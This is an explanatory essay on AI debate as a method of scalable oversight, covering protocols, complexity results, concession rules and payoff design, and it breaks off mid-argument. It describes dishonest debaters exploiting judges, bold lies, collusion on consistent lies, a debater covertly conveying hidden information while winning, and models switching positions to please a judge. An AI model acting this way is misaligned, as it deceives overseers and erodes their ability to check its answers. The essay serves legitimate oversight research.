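# How answers get revised in AI debate: concession, commitment, judging, amplification and selection

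## The debate game and what can be revised in it

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising an AI system that knows more, or reasons better, than whoever has to check its work. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them won. The verdict can serve as the answer to the question. Developers can also use it to train the systems by rewarding the winner, so that over many debates they learn to answer and argue in the ways that win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways to keep supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors.

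### Why a judge might want a debate

Much of the training of today's AI assistants relies on people, or models standing in for them, to score the assistants' answers. Training then pushes the assistant towards whatever scores well. A scorer that can't tell a right answer from a wrong one can only reward what sounds right. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in a write-up of OpenAI's 2019 research on *AI safety via debate*, compare this to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect physics. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, asked, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

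Irving and his co-authors sort tasks by how much a person can do unaided. A person can demonstrate some tasks. They can't perform others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, but can recognise when these are done well. In a third group, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, even with an explanation. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its objection may also be mistaken. The first system therefore needs a chance to reply, and the reply may have its own flaw. In debate, the two systems continue this exchange until they reach a point the person can settle.

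The board game Go illustrates why that might work. A novice can't tell whether a single move by a champion program is good. But if a copy of the program replies and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score without having learned to play like a champion. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury, with the dispute narrowing to simpler and simpler matters of fact.

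### The 2018 protocol

The basic game has five parts:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to make its own chance of winning as large as possible.

The judge needs instructions on what counts as winning. Irving and colleagues suggest, for example, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

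The payoff is *zero-sum*, meaning one debater gains exactly what the other loses. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the judge picks the first debater with probability *p*, then the first debater's expected payoff is 2*p* − 1 and the second's is 1 − 2*p*, which sum to zero. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a similar rule at Google DeepMind. One debater solved a mathematics problem, the other criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged the exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. These rewards sum to one, but subtracting a half from each would make them sum to zero without changing either debater's incentives.

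Debaters are trained by *self-play*, in which a model competes against copies of itself and learns from each verdict in both roles. Self-play had already produced champion programs for Go and chess. In debate, it also keeps the two sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent could not refute.

The designers care about where this process settles. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hope that at every equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This hope rests on their central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiment can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. They also knew of no theory that explains why self-play should settle at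 an equilibrium at all.

After training, the developers can drop the debate and have the model do only the second step, stating its answer, because the training debates have already shaped that answer. The human judge's workload can also be reduced, because a model that has learned to predict human verdicts can judge most of the training debates instead.

### Nine primes or eight

To show how a dispute narrows, Barnes and colleagues ask how many prime numbers there are up to 20, a question small enough to check by hand. One debater says nine and the other says eight, which is correct (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). A judge might be unable to count the primes up to 20 reliably but still able to test a handful of numbers.

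Suppose the first debater says there are nine primes up to 20 and the second says there are eight. They can split the range at 10. If neither disputes that there are four primes from 11 to 20, the first debater must claim five primes up to 10, and the second four. The judge can now ignore everything above 10. The next split is at 5. Both sides can accept that there are three primes up to 5, so they disagree only about whether there are two primes from 6 to 10 or one. This range has to stay fixed, since the first debater could otherwise include 5 and count it twice. The judge checks 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, finds that only 7 is prime, and awards the debate to the second debater.

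The method works because true parts can't add up to a false total. If the first debater splits a wrong count in two, at least one of the parts is also wrong, and the second debater only has to point to it. Irving and colleagues describe the same halving for ranges far too long to search. Each round cuts the disputed range in half, so about twenty rounds reduce a million numbers to one. The judge adds, subtracts and tests a single number for primality.

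Counting is an easy case, though, because an honest debater that can count can always tell which half contains the mistake. It is far from clear that arguments about physics or policy can be divided so neatly.

### Who chooses the answers

In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers and nobody has to lie. Most experiments instead use *assigned roles*, where the experimenter tells each debater which answer to defend, usually one right and one wrong. Irving and colleagues did this in their own experiment, reasoning that if an honest debater beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy and a well-trained system would arrive at it. Under *open roles*, a debater chooses what to argue for.

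Debate formats differ in how freely debaters can choose which answer to defend. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied a version where one debater argues for the answer it would have given if asked directly, and the other must take the opposite side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let a proposer give its own answer and a critic choose whether to agree with it, a format they call proposer-critic debate. Neither side may switch once the arguing starts, but both can win, so the format gives up the strict opposition of the original game.

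Whether a debater chose its answer or was assigned it affects whether abandoning a wrong answer counts as correcting a mistake. A debater assigned a wrong answer is following instructions, and if it abandons the answer, it has only stopped following them. If the debater chose the answer itself, it may believe it, to whatever extent a model believes things, so a change of position could be a real correction.

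To test whether the second debater adds anything, researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is right exactly half the time, and the judge may ask questions. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a judge faces one persuasive expert and has nobody to contradict it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) admit that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the adviser so often has to defend a false answer. They therefore also tested *open consultancy*, in which the adviser argues for the answer it chooses. This is close to ordinary chatbot use, since, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's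 answer is already in a consultancy.

### Four ways to replace a wrong answer

In the earlier example, a debater said there were nine primes up to 20. The correct answer, eight, could replace nine in several different places, and people who talk about AI systems "revising their answers" in debate don't always mean the same one.

The debater itself might give way halfway through, for example by saying that there are only four primes up to 10 after all, or by withdrawing its claim that nine is prime. Under the 2018 rules, a debater that switches arguments has admitted defeat and loses. There is some reason for this harsh rule, since a dishonest debater could also use the freedom to change its story. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs took turns revealing a total of six pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw only those pixels. The honest program won on 88.9%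 of the images when the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, but on 74.4% when the dishonest one could adapt during the game. A judge who sees a changed claim in a transcript would therefore have to tell whether the debater is correcting a mistake or trying to avoid being caught in a lie.

Alternatively, both debaters keep their answers throughout and the judge changes their mind. Most experiments measure this. Michael and colleagues had judges record a probability for each answer before the debate and again at every turn, so readers can see when the judges' views changed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for their answer before and after a debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while results for language models were mixed. Changing the judge's mind isn't good in itself.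 Irving and colleagues note that a debate is not working if every new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end.

Training can also revise the model itself. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) describes the intended sequence, in which two systems debate, a human judges, and the developers reward the systems accordingly, hoping that they learn to be honest in the process. Neither debater has to change position during the debate. If the debater that answered nine loses, the loss adjusts the model's parameters, making the model slightly more likely to answer eight the next time someone asks. Training follows the verdict even when it is wrong, so if the judge wrongly accepts nine, the model becomes more likely to give that answer.

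Finally, several models can answer a question, read one another's answers, and answer again. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about counting the gems in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model made algebra mistakes and answered 225, while another correctly answered 595. Each then received the other's solution and was asked to update its response. The first copy accepted the correct number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. After another exchange, it also answered 595.

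These kinds of revision can occur separately. A judge can change an answer from nine to eight while the debater who said nine concedes nothing, and the debate still counts as successful under the 2018 rules. A debater can also concede every point to a judge who had the right answer from the start.

### Two procedures called debate

The treasure-chest exchange comes from a separate line of research that also uses the word "debate". In *judged debate*, the kind that Irving and colleagues proposed, two debaters argue before a judge who decides the winner. In *multi-agent debate*, several models read one another's answers and each answers again, usually with a final vote and no judge. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) formally defines the second procedure. In each round, every model receives the question, its own previous response and the other models' previous responses, and the majority answer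 after the last round is final. Elasky and colleagues carefully distinguish the two kinds of debate, and the distinction is worth keeping because they have little in common apart from the name.

Judged debate is a supervision tool for cases where someone weaker has to control something stronger. It sets the debaters against each other and, in its original form, penalizes a debater for agreeing with the opponent. Multi-agent debate is a way to get better answers from existing models. It invites every participant to change its mind and treats agreement as a good outcome. We can therefore learn little about one from evidence about the other. For example, we can't infer from three copies of a model tending to converge whether a layperson could identify the honest debater when two debaters refuse to agree.

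Some recent work does fall between them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the non-expert judge but has the models cooperate instead of compete. The models look for the points on which they disagree, examine the evidence together, and either reach consensus or isolate the crux for the judge to consider. Judges in the experiments were right 62.1% of the time, against 49.2% with standard debate.

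## How debate picks out and pays for arguments

Even a long debate covers only a tiny part of what someone could say about a hard question. Irving and colleagues argue that this can be enough for the judge to reach the right answer if each debater attacks the weakest part of the other's case.

### One path through the arguments

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. A judge who stopped listening here would pick Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side doubts that another statement would change the judge's mind, and gives up.

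Alice and Bob have left out almost everything, including the beaches, the summer weather in Alaska and the whole of Hawaii. Every possible statement, with every possible reply branching off it, would form an enormous tree, and the debate is a single path through it. The judge can still learn something about the rest of the tree from this path, because strong opponents chose it. Alice could have objected to anything about Bali and picked the objection she thought most damaging. If Bob can answer that one, he could probably have answered the others. This inference depends on how well Alice searched, because the judge won't hear about a serious problem with Bali if she overlooks it.

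Debates can stay short only if refuting one point is enough to win. In competitive debating between people, a team loses marks for leaving some of its opponent's arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues instead want the judge to treat a flaw in any one argument as decisive, even when the opponent made several. That seems right for a proof, where one bad step ruins the conclusion, but not for a case built from many weak clues. For such cases, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each clue, and that opponents attack only the clues whose stated confidence is too high.

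### What the PSPACE result says

Irving and colleagues make the idea precise by replacing the human judge with a computer program, *H*, that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, which is the usual definition of a practical computation. Suppose first that one AI system gives an answer *x* to a question *q* and the judge checks it. The system can establish "yes" whenever

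∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*),

that is, whenever some *x* exists that the judge would accept. These are the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once someone has found them. Now let an opponent reply with *y*. The first system wins if it has a statement that survives every reply:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*).

Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go and exact counts of collections far too large to list. The judge checks only the last step of the line of argument that two perfect players have chosen.

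The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies *H* without error. No debate between real systems meets these conditions, and Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy. The theorem also fits badly with questions about chance, because a dishonest debater simulating a random process could choose the "random" noise so that every step looks plausible while the final outcome is wildly improbable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a further major obstacle for debaters with limited computing power, which is that one side can produce, with little computation, a dishonest argument that the other has no efficient way to refute.

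### How little the judge has to read

The 2018 theorem leaves open how much of the debate the judge must examine. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that a judge has to inspect, in the input and the transcript together, to decide correctly. They prove that this number can be proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input, for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. (This is PSPACE with a little extra help that depends only on the input's length.)

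In the proof, Alice writes out an entire computation, one elementary step at a time. Bob accepts it or names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, then checks Alice's result for it against the two values that went into it. Naming one step out of *m* takes log₂ *m* bits and the check takes three more, so the judge reads about 23 bits for a computation of a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries however hard the problem is. That looks slightly low, since their own formula gives 43, still a very small number, if the judge's computation has a trillion steps.

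Alice still has to write out all trillion steps, so only the judge does less work. The proof also assumes all-powerful debaters, and judging whether a policy is fair is not as simple for a human as reading a single bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters and debates between actual language models among their open problems.

Debaters can usually win in more than one way, so even a correct verdict leaves them some freedom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models a debater that wants both to win and to convey something unrelated to the question. It shades each claim too slightly to put the win at risk, but the amount it conveys can still grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Competition can therefore eliminate losing arguments, but it does much less to determine which winning arguments the judge hears.

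### Why a debater should never admit a mistake

Under the zero-sum payoff, a debater whose chance of winning is *p* expects 2*p* − 1. Suppose that it realises halfway through that its answer is wrong. If it says so, it loses for certain and gets −1. If it argues on, the gain over admitting the mistake is

(2*p* − 1) − (−1) = 2*p*.

This is positive whenever the judge has any chance at all of getting the verdict wrong. A debater with a 5% chance expects −0.9 from arguing on, which is bad but better than −1. However hopeless the position, honesty about the mistake never pays more, and it pays the same only when *p* is exactly zero. (Later proposals change the payoff so that a debater can concede without taking the full loss.)

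Training makes a model more likely to persist in a mistake, even if the model hasn't worked any of this out, because it loses every training debate in which it admits a mistake and wins some of those in which it persists.

Irving and colleagues accept this consequence. If Alice answers the case for Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", they say Bob should win, even though Hawaii may well be the best of the three choices. They admit this would be strange in a conversation between people, who learn from each other as they talk. But they are interested in the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available and Alice would have opened with Hawaii. On this view, losing teaches Alice to give a better first answer. However, every debater trained so far is imperfect, and an imperfect debater will sometimes notice its mistake too late.

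A losing debater also has a reason to gamble. Irving and colleagues compare this debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a big, risky fight. The fight lowers the player's expected score but can improve the chance of winning, which is all that matters because a loss by forty points counts the same as a loss by one. In a debate, the gamble might be a search for a subtle argument that both sides had missed, which would be useful, or it might be a bold lie.

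One proposal is for the judge to give a debater a score between −1 and 1 instead of naming a winner, with the opponent receiving the negative of that score. To see why this might help, suppose a debater who tells the truth is certain to score −0.2. If the debater lies, it has a 20% chance of scoring 0.1; otherwise the opponent exposes the lie and the debater scores −1. If every win counts as 1 and every loss as −1, telling the truth is worth −1 and lying is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, so the debater should lie. If the score itself counts, telling the truth is worth −0.2 and lying is worth 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.78, so the debater should tell the truth. But the judge now has to decide how far ahead a debater is, which is harder than deciding who won.

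They also suggest using a new pair of debaters at every step, each rewarded only for its own statement. The Alice at step seven would then have no stake in a lie told by the Alice at step two. This again makes the judge's task harder. For example, an amateur can see who won a game of Go but usually can't tell which move in the middle was the mistake. They reject the more obvious idea of rewarding both debaters when both are honest, because nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to reward it, and two debaters with a shared reward could agree on a consistent set of lies.

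### A small model in which truth wins or loses

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model simple enough to show when the zero-sum payoff favours the truth. In their *feature debate*, the world is a long list of features, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. The debaters see the whole list. They give answers *a*₁ and *a*₂, then take turns revealing one feature each, and they can't lie about what they reveal. After each has revealed *N* features, the judge forms the best estimate *f̂* that the evidence allows. The first debater's payoff is

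*u*₁ = |*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|,

and the second's is the negative of this. A debater therefore does well by being closer than its opponent to what the judge ends up believing.

In a simple example, three switches are each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether all three are on. They are, so the true answer is 1. The honest debater says 1 and the liar says 0. Before the debate, the judge puts the probability that all three are on at 1/8. This probability doubles each time the honest debater reveals a switch that is on, while the liar reveals irrelevant features.

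| Features each debater reveals | Judge's final estimate | Honest debater's payoff | Liar's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With three turns each, the true answer wins outright. With one turn each, the liar wins without saying anything relevant, and the best answer for either debater is 1/4, which correctly predicts the judge's belief but describes the switches poorly. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that debate finds the truth if each side has at least as many turns as there are relevant features. With one turn fewer, the error can be as large as possible.

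This failure depends on debaters being unable to question each other. If the honest debater could ask which switch is off, the liar would have to name one, and the judge could check it. The prime-counting debate works for the same reason. But a similar failure probably happens in freer debates whenever the true answer takes longer to explain than the judge is willing to listen.

Kovařík and Carey found two other ways for a debate to go wrong. A dishonest debater can stall by repeatedly raising unlikely problems, each of which takes its opponent a turn to explain away. The judge's view can also swing back and forth. Suppose there are three switches, each with a 10% chance of being on, and the question is whether an odd number are on. If all three are on, the judge's probability that the answer is yes starts at 24%, then moves to 82%, 10% and finally 100% as the debaters reveal each switch.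 A judge who runs out of patience after two switches will be 90% confident in the wrong answer.

When the order of speaking matters this much, the last speaker has an advantage that designers can measure. Kovařík and Carey suggest running a debate in both orders. If swapping the order changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from finding the truth. Order doesn't matter when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as in a list of pros and cons, because each side presents its strongest items and the judge reaches the same final belief whoever goes first.

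### Debaters who dislike changing their minds

The debaters so far have cared only about the verdict. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, model people who want to believe true things but find it unpleasant to change their minds. A debater's utility is

*u* = *w* · *v* − *d*,

where *v* is the number of true beliefs it holds at the end, *d* is the number of times it changed its mind about something, and *w* is the weight it gives to truth. With *w* = 2.5, a debater would accept two changes of mind to gain one true belief, but not three.

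Each debater starts with a random opinion on every proposition. An argument of the form "*p*, therefore *q*" rules out any set of opinions in which *p* is true and *q* is false. A debater who held such a set moves to the nearest one that remains. The debaters choose from 17 strategies, which range from forcing revisions with every argument to refusing to take part.

When the debaters put little weight on truth (low *w*), both typically walk away in equilibrium, which leaves each of them right about half of the propositions. When *w* is high and the debate is short, both argue in the boldest way and collective accuracy is at its best. In longer debates, one debater often makes the disruptive arguments while the other free-rides with milder ones that are less likely to unsettle its own opinions. In a narrow range of *w*, caring more about truth can make the pair less accurate. Neither debater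 has a single best strategy in that range, so both must randomize. Each has to keep the opponent indifferent between its own options, and the more the opponent cares about truth, the more often this requires frustrating it.

It would be a mistake to apply these equilibria to trained models. Handfield and colleagues find some room for cooperation in every version of their game that they measured, whereas a zero-sum debate has none. An AI debater gets no reward for ending up with true beliefs, and it can't leave the debate. Its payoff also doesn't include a dislike of changing its mind. Under the 2018 rules, the penalty for revising comes from the verdict, and the designers could remove that penalty. It probably does hold more generally that when revising carries a penalty, rewarding accuracy a bit more may not be enough to produce revision, and can even backfire.

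### Who chooses the position

A debater who is assigned an answer to defend learns little about answering questions from losing. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes models that had to argue for the right answer exactly half of the time and were rewarded for persuading the judge of something false the other half, a setup that deliberately imitated misaligned systems. The 2018 game avoids this by letting debaters choose their answers.

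The open-role debates of Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave debaters less freedom than that, because no debater chose which answer to defend. The researchers reused existing debates with assigned roles and picked out the debater whose assigned answer happened to match the model's own.

Michael and colleagues recommend training a debater to generate its own answer and then convince an AI judge of it. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained their mathematics solver in roughly this way. Losing then counts against the model's own answer, but this changes little within the debate. If the rules hold the solver to its first answer, as in the proposer-critic format of Elasky and colleagues, a solver that learns of its error from the critique can win only if the judge misses the error.

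### Do models argue better for what they believe?

All of these rules raise the question of what a model does when the winning view differs from its own. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with moral dilemmas and other questions that have no agreed answer. They asked four models (GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 of these questions, five times each, and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

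Next, they asked a model which side it wanted to defend, and described a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's belief. A model that put duty above retribution, for instance, would face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes. The models often abandoned their own position for one the judge would like, but rarely did so without a description of the judge. So letting a debater choose its position doesn't ensure that it will argue for what it believes, and the zero-sum payoff gives it no reason to.

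The debates had a different judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective. Each debater spoke three times per debate, and each model argued both sides of every question. Carro and colleagues rated the models' persuasiveness on an Elo scale, as used in chess, and all four models scored higher when arguing for what they believed. When the debaters took turns instead of speaking simultaneously, the judge in five of the six model pairings strongly favoured whoever spoke second. Kovařík and Carey treat this kind of order effect as a warning sign.

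Carro and colleagues take the persuasiveness result as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. I would be more cautious because of their own data.

Across the 24 verdicts on each question in the simultaneous debates, the judge picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average, whichever model was defending it, so it evidently strongly favored one side on many questions. If the debaters tended to believe the side the judge favored, they would have won more often when arguing for what they believed, even if they were no better at telling the truth than at lying.

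A separate comparison suggests the opposite. GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for that model's belief and one against it, without being told which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that their way of measuring beliefs is fairly weak and that they had no human judges.

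### The case for holding debaters to their positions

The best reason to forbid a debater from changing its answer is that the judge then always hears the strongest opposition. Two copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If they may agree whenever they like, they will sometimes agree on a wrong answer, and a judge who can't check it alone will hear nothing against it. A debater that has to oppose the answer will look for problems with it even if it believes the answer is right. Elasky and colleagues give a similar reason for adding an independent critic, who can bring up contrary evidence that an answer's author would leave out. They add that the judge has to check the critic's claims and not simply repeat them.

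Fixed positions also make lying harder, because the honest debater has only one claim to refute. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues found that making the liar name its false digit in advance mattered more when the judge saw less of the image. When the judge saw four pixels, the honest program won 85.2% of the time against a liar that had to commit to a digit, and 59.7% against one that could adapt.

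It's less clear that opposition is also the best way to train a model. In the theoretical analysis in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), setting debaters against each other can work less well for learning than having them cooperate, and small amounts of noise in the judge's feedback can do disproportionate damage. A rule that the judge must always hear an opponent may therefore help check a single answer but be a poor way to teach the model to give better ones.

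## Letting a debater concede

A debater can concede an objection or the whole debate. Suppose it says that there are eight primes up to 20 and that all of them are odd. If its opponent points out that 2 is prime, the debater can accept the correction and still be right that there are eight. If it had said there were nine, accepting that there are eight would mean conceding the debate.

Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, either admission can lose the debate. Later, researchers at OpenAI wrote rules that let a debater accept an objection and continue, and Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, designed a scoring scheme under which a beaten debater does best by conceding.

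### The cede-or-challenge rule

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed the OpenAI rules in 2019 while running debates between people on physics puzzles. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often ignored awkward questions, and judges lost track of which objections anyone had answered. The new rules therefore make each debater respond to every objection. A round starts from a claim, which one debater defends, and an objection to it, which the other defends. It then goes as follows:

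1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four supporting claims. The whole argument has to fit into 250 characters.
2. Both then raise objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. They can object to a single claim or to the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater cedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A ceded objection becomes part of that argument.
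4. If there are any challenged objections, one of them becomes the subject of a new round, and whoever wins the new round wins the debate.
5. The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or the rounds reach a fixed limit. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it.

A debater who challenges an objection stakes the entire debate on it. When several objections were challenged, Barnes and colleagues had no settled way to choose one, so they let the dishonest debater choose, which made the test harder for the honest debater.

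In the debate about primes, the debater that said nine claimed five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. If it cedes the objection that there are only four up to 10, its counts add up to eight and no longer support its answer. It therefore has to challenge the objection, which moves the debate to a smaller range where the judge can find the mistake. The debater that said eight can safely cede that 2 is even, because its count doesn't depend on the remark about odd numbers.

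However, a debater's payoff still depends only on whether it wins or loses. It can use the rule to drop a bad supporting claim, but it gains nothing by giving up a bad answer.

### What a concession tells the judge

When the debaters cede every objection before the round limit, the judge has to decide based on points that nobody has argued out. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that any ceded objection would more likely than not have convinced the judge if the debaters had argued over it. The judge should also assume that the remaining claims have no obvious objections, since an opponent would have raised them.

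This natural reading of a concession is right only if debaters concede for the right reasons. Debaters decide whether to concede by considering how the judge will react, but how the judge should react depends on when debaters concede. Barnes and colleagues say they haven't resolved this circularity and are "pretty sure" their instruction to the judge is wrong.

A dishonest debater that currently has a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection, however poor, with a better than 10% chance of success. The honest debater should challenge the objection only if its chance of winning that argument is higher than its chance of winning the debate after conceding the objection.

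Suppose the dishonest debater raises a false objection that the judge would accept 20% of the time, so the honest debater wins 80% of the time if it challenges. If the point is minor and conceding it would leave the honest debater with an 85% chance of winning, it should concede, even though the objection is false. The judge then assumes that the objection would probably have held up in a debate, when it would have failed 80% of the time.

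If the judge takes the ceded objection so seriously that the honest debater's chance of winning after ceding drops to 70%, the honest debater should challenge it instead. Debaters would then cede only their weaker points, so each concession would be stronger evidence against the debater that made it, and the judge would have reason to count it even more heavily. There may be a point at which the weight the judge gives concessions matches how debaters actually concede, but Barnes and colleagues don't identify one. Their instruction works reasonably well for a debater whose chance after ceding is about even, because that debater cedes only objections it would lose at least half the time. It works badly for a debater that is far ahead, because that debater can let false objections pass and still be likely to win.

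The judge is also instructed to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. Anything both debaters accept must then be true, including an objection that one raises and the other concedes. Barnes and colleagues argue that this assumption does no harm to the best strategy, because if honesty beats every dishonest strategy before such a judge, the best debaters will be honest. Early in training, though, both debaters may be wrong, and a concession may mean only that one of them missed a good reply. Barnes and colleagues say they haven't worked out how the assumption affects training, and they worry that the judge might reward complete honesty without reliably rewarding a debater for becoming somewhat less dishonest.

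### Making it pay to give up

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski assumes that every bad argument, including a bad rebuttal, has a rebuttal that would show the judge what is wrong with it. The difficulty is getting debaters to produce true rebuttals and to stop when they have none.

In his version, one debater makes a proposal and the two then take turns. The debate may end at random after each turn. The judge considers only the latest statement and assumes that nobody will rebut it. A debater gets +1 for an apparently decisive rebuttal of the previous statement, and the opponent gets −2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0. These scores add up over the debate, and there is no final verdict.

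Demski's example is a person who has found a $100 bill and asks what to do with it:

- The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second replies that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for the office instead. The judge is convinced, so the second AI gets +1 and the first gets −2.
- The first AI answers that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat donuts. The judge is convinced again, so the first AI gets +1 and the second gets −2.
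- The second AI concedes and scores 0 for the turn.

Both finish on −1. Every successful rebuttal costs the pair one point in total, so the game isn't zero-sum.

Adding up the scores from each turn matters because a debater can't undo its earlier losses by winning at the end. It therefore faces the same choice on every turn, whatever it has said so far. With a single final verdict, a debater that has lied once has a reason to keep lying.

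### Why the penalty has to be more than one point

Suppose a debater has no true reply left. It can concede and score 0. Alternatively, it can make a false rebuttal that convinces the judge for the moment and earns +1. The debate then ends with probability *p*, and the debater keeps its point. Otherwise the opponent exposes the lie and the debater loses *L* points. The expected payoff from lying is

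1 − (1 − *p*)*L*.

If *L* = 1, this equals *p*, so lying is better than conceding whenever the debater has any chance of having the last word. If *L* = 2, it equals 2*p* − 1, and conceding is better if *p* is less than one half.

Demski gave up the zero-sum payoff because lying is a losing bet only if the penalty is larger than the reward. If a rebuttal simply transferred one point from one debater to the other, a liar would gain a point and, at worst, lose it again.

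Real opponents don't catch every lie. If the opponent exposes a false rebuttal with probability *q* when the debate continues, lying is worth

1 − (1 − *p*)*qL*.

With a penalty of two points, conceding is better only if *q*(1 − *p*) is greater than one half. The more likely the debate is to end after each turn, the better opponents have to be at exposing lies.

| Chance that the debate ends after a turn | Payoff from lying if *L* = 1 and exposure is certain | Payoff from lying if *L* = 2 and exposure is certain | Chance of exposure needed for conceding to be better if *L* = 2 |
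|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | more than 56% |
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.5 | more than 67% |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | more than 83% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | impossible |

A much larger penalty might seem to solve this, but it would also fall on honest debaters. Suppose an opponent can answer a true rebuttal with a convincing lie with probability *r*. By the same calculation, a true rebuttal is worth making only if (1 − *p*)*rL* is less than 1. For the scheme to silence liars without silencing honest critics, we need

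*r* < 1 / ((1 − *p*)*L*) < *q*.

If the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, a two-point penalty puts the middle term at about 56%, and a four-point penalty lowers it to about 28%. Liars would then give up even if opponents caught them only 30% of the time, but a critic with a true objection would also stay silent if there were a 30% chance of a convincing false reply. So the size of the penalty can't make up for a judge who finds lies as convincing as the truth. Demski later said that the chance of a dishonest reply has to be below 50% in all cases, which he called "a pretty high bar".

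### The danger that debaters spare each other

Kovařík, who built the feature-debate model with Carey, had already argued against changes of this kind in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020). He considers a debater that notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Mentioning the flaw would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but keep quiet if both debaters lose when the judge is confused.

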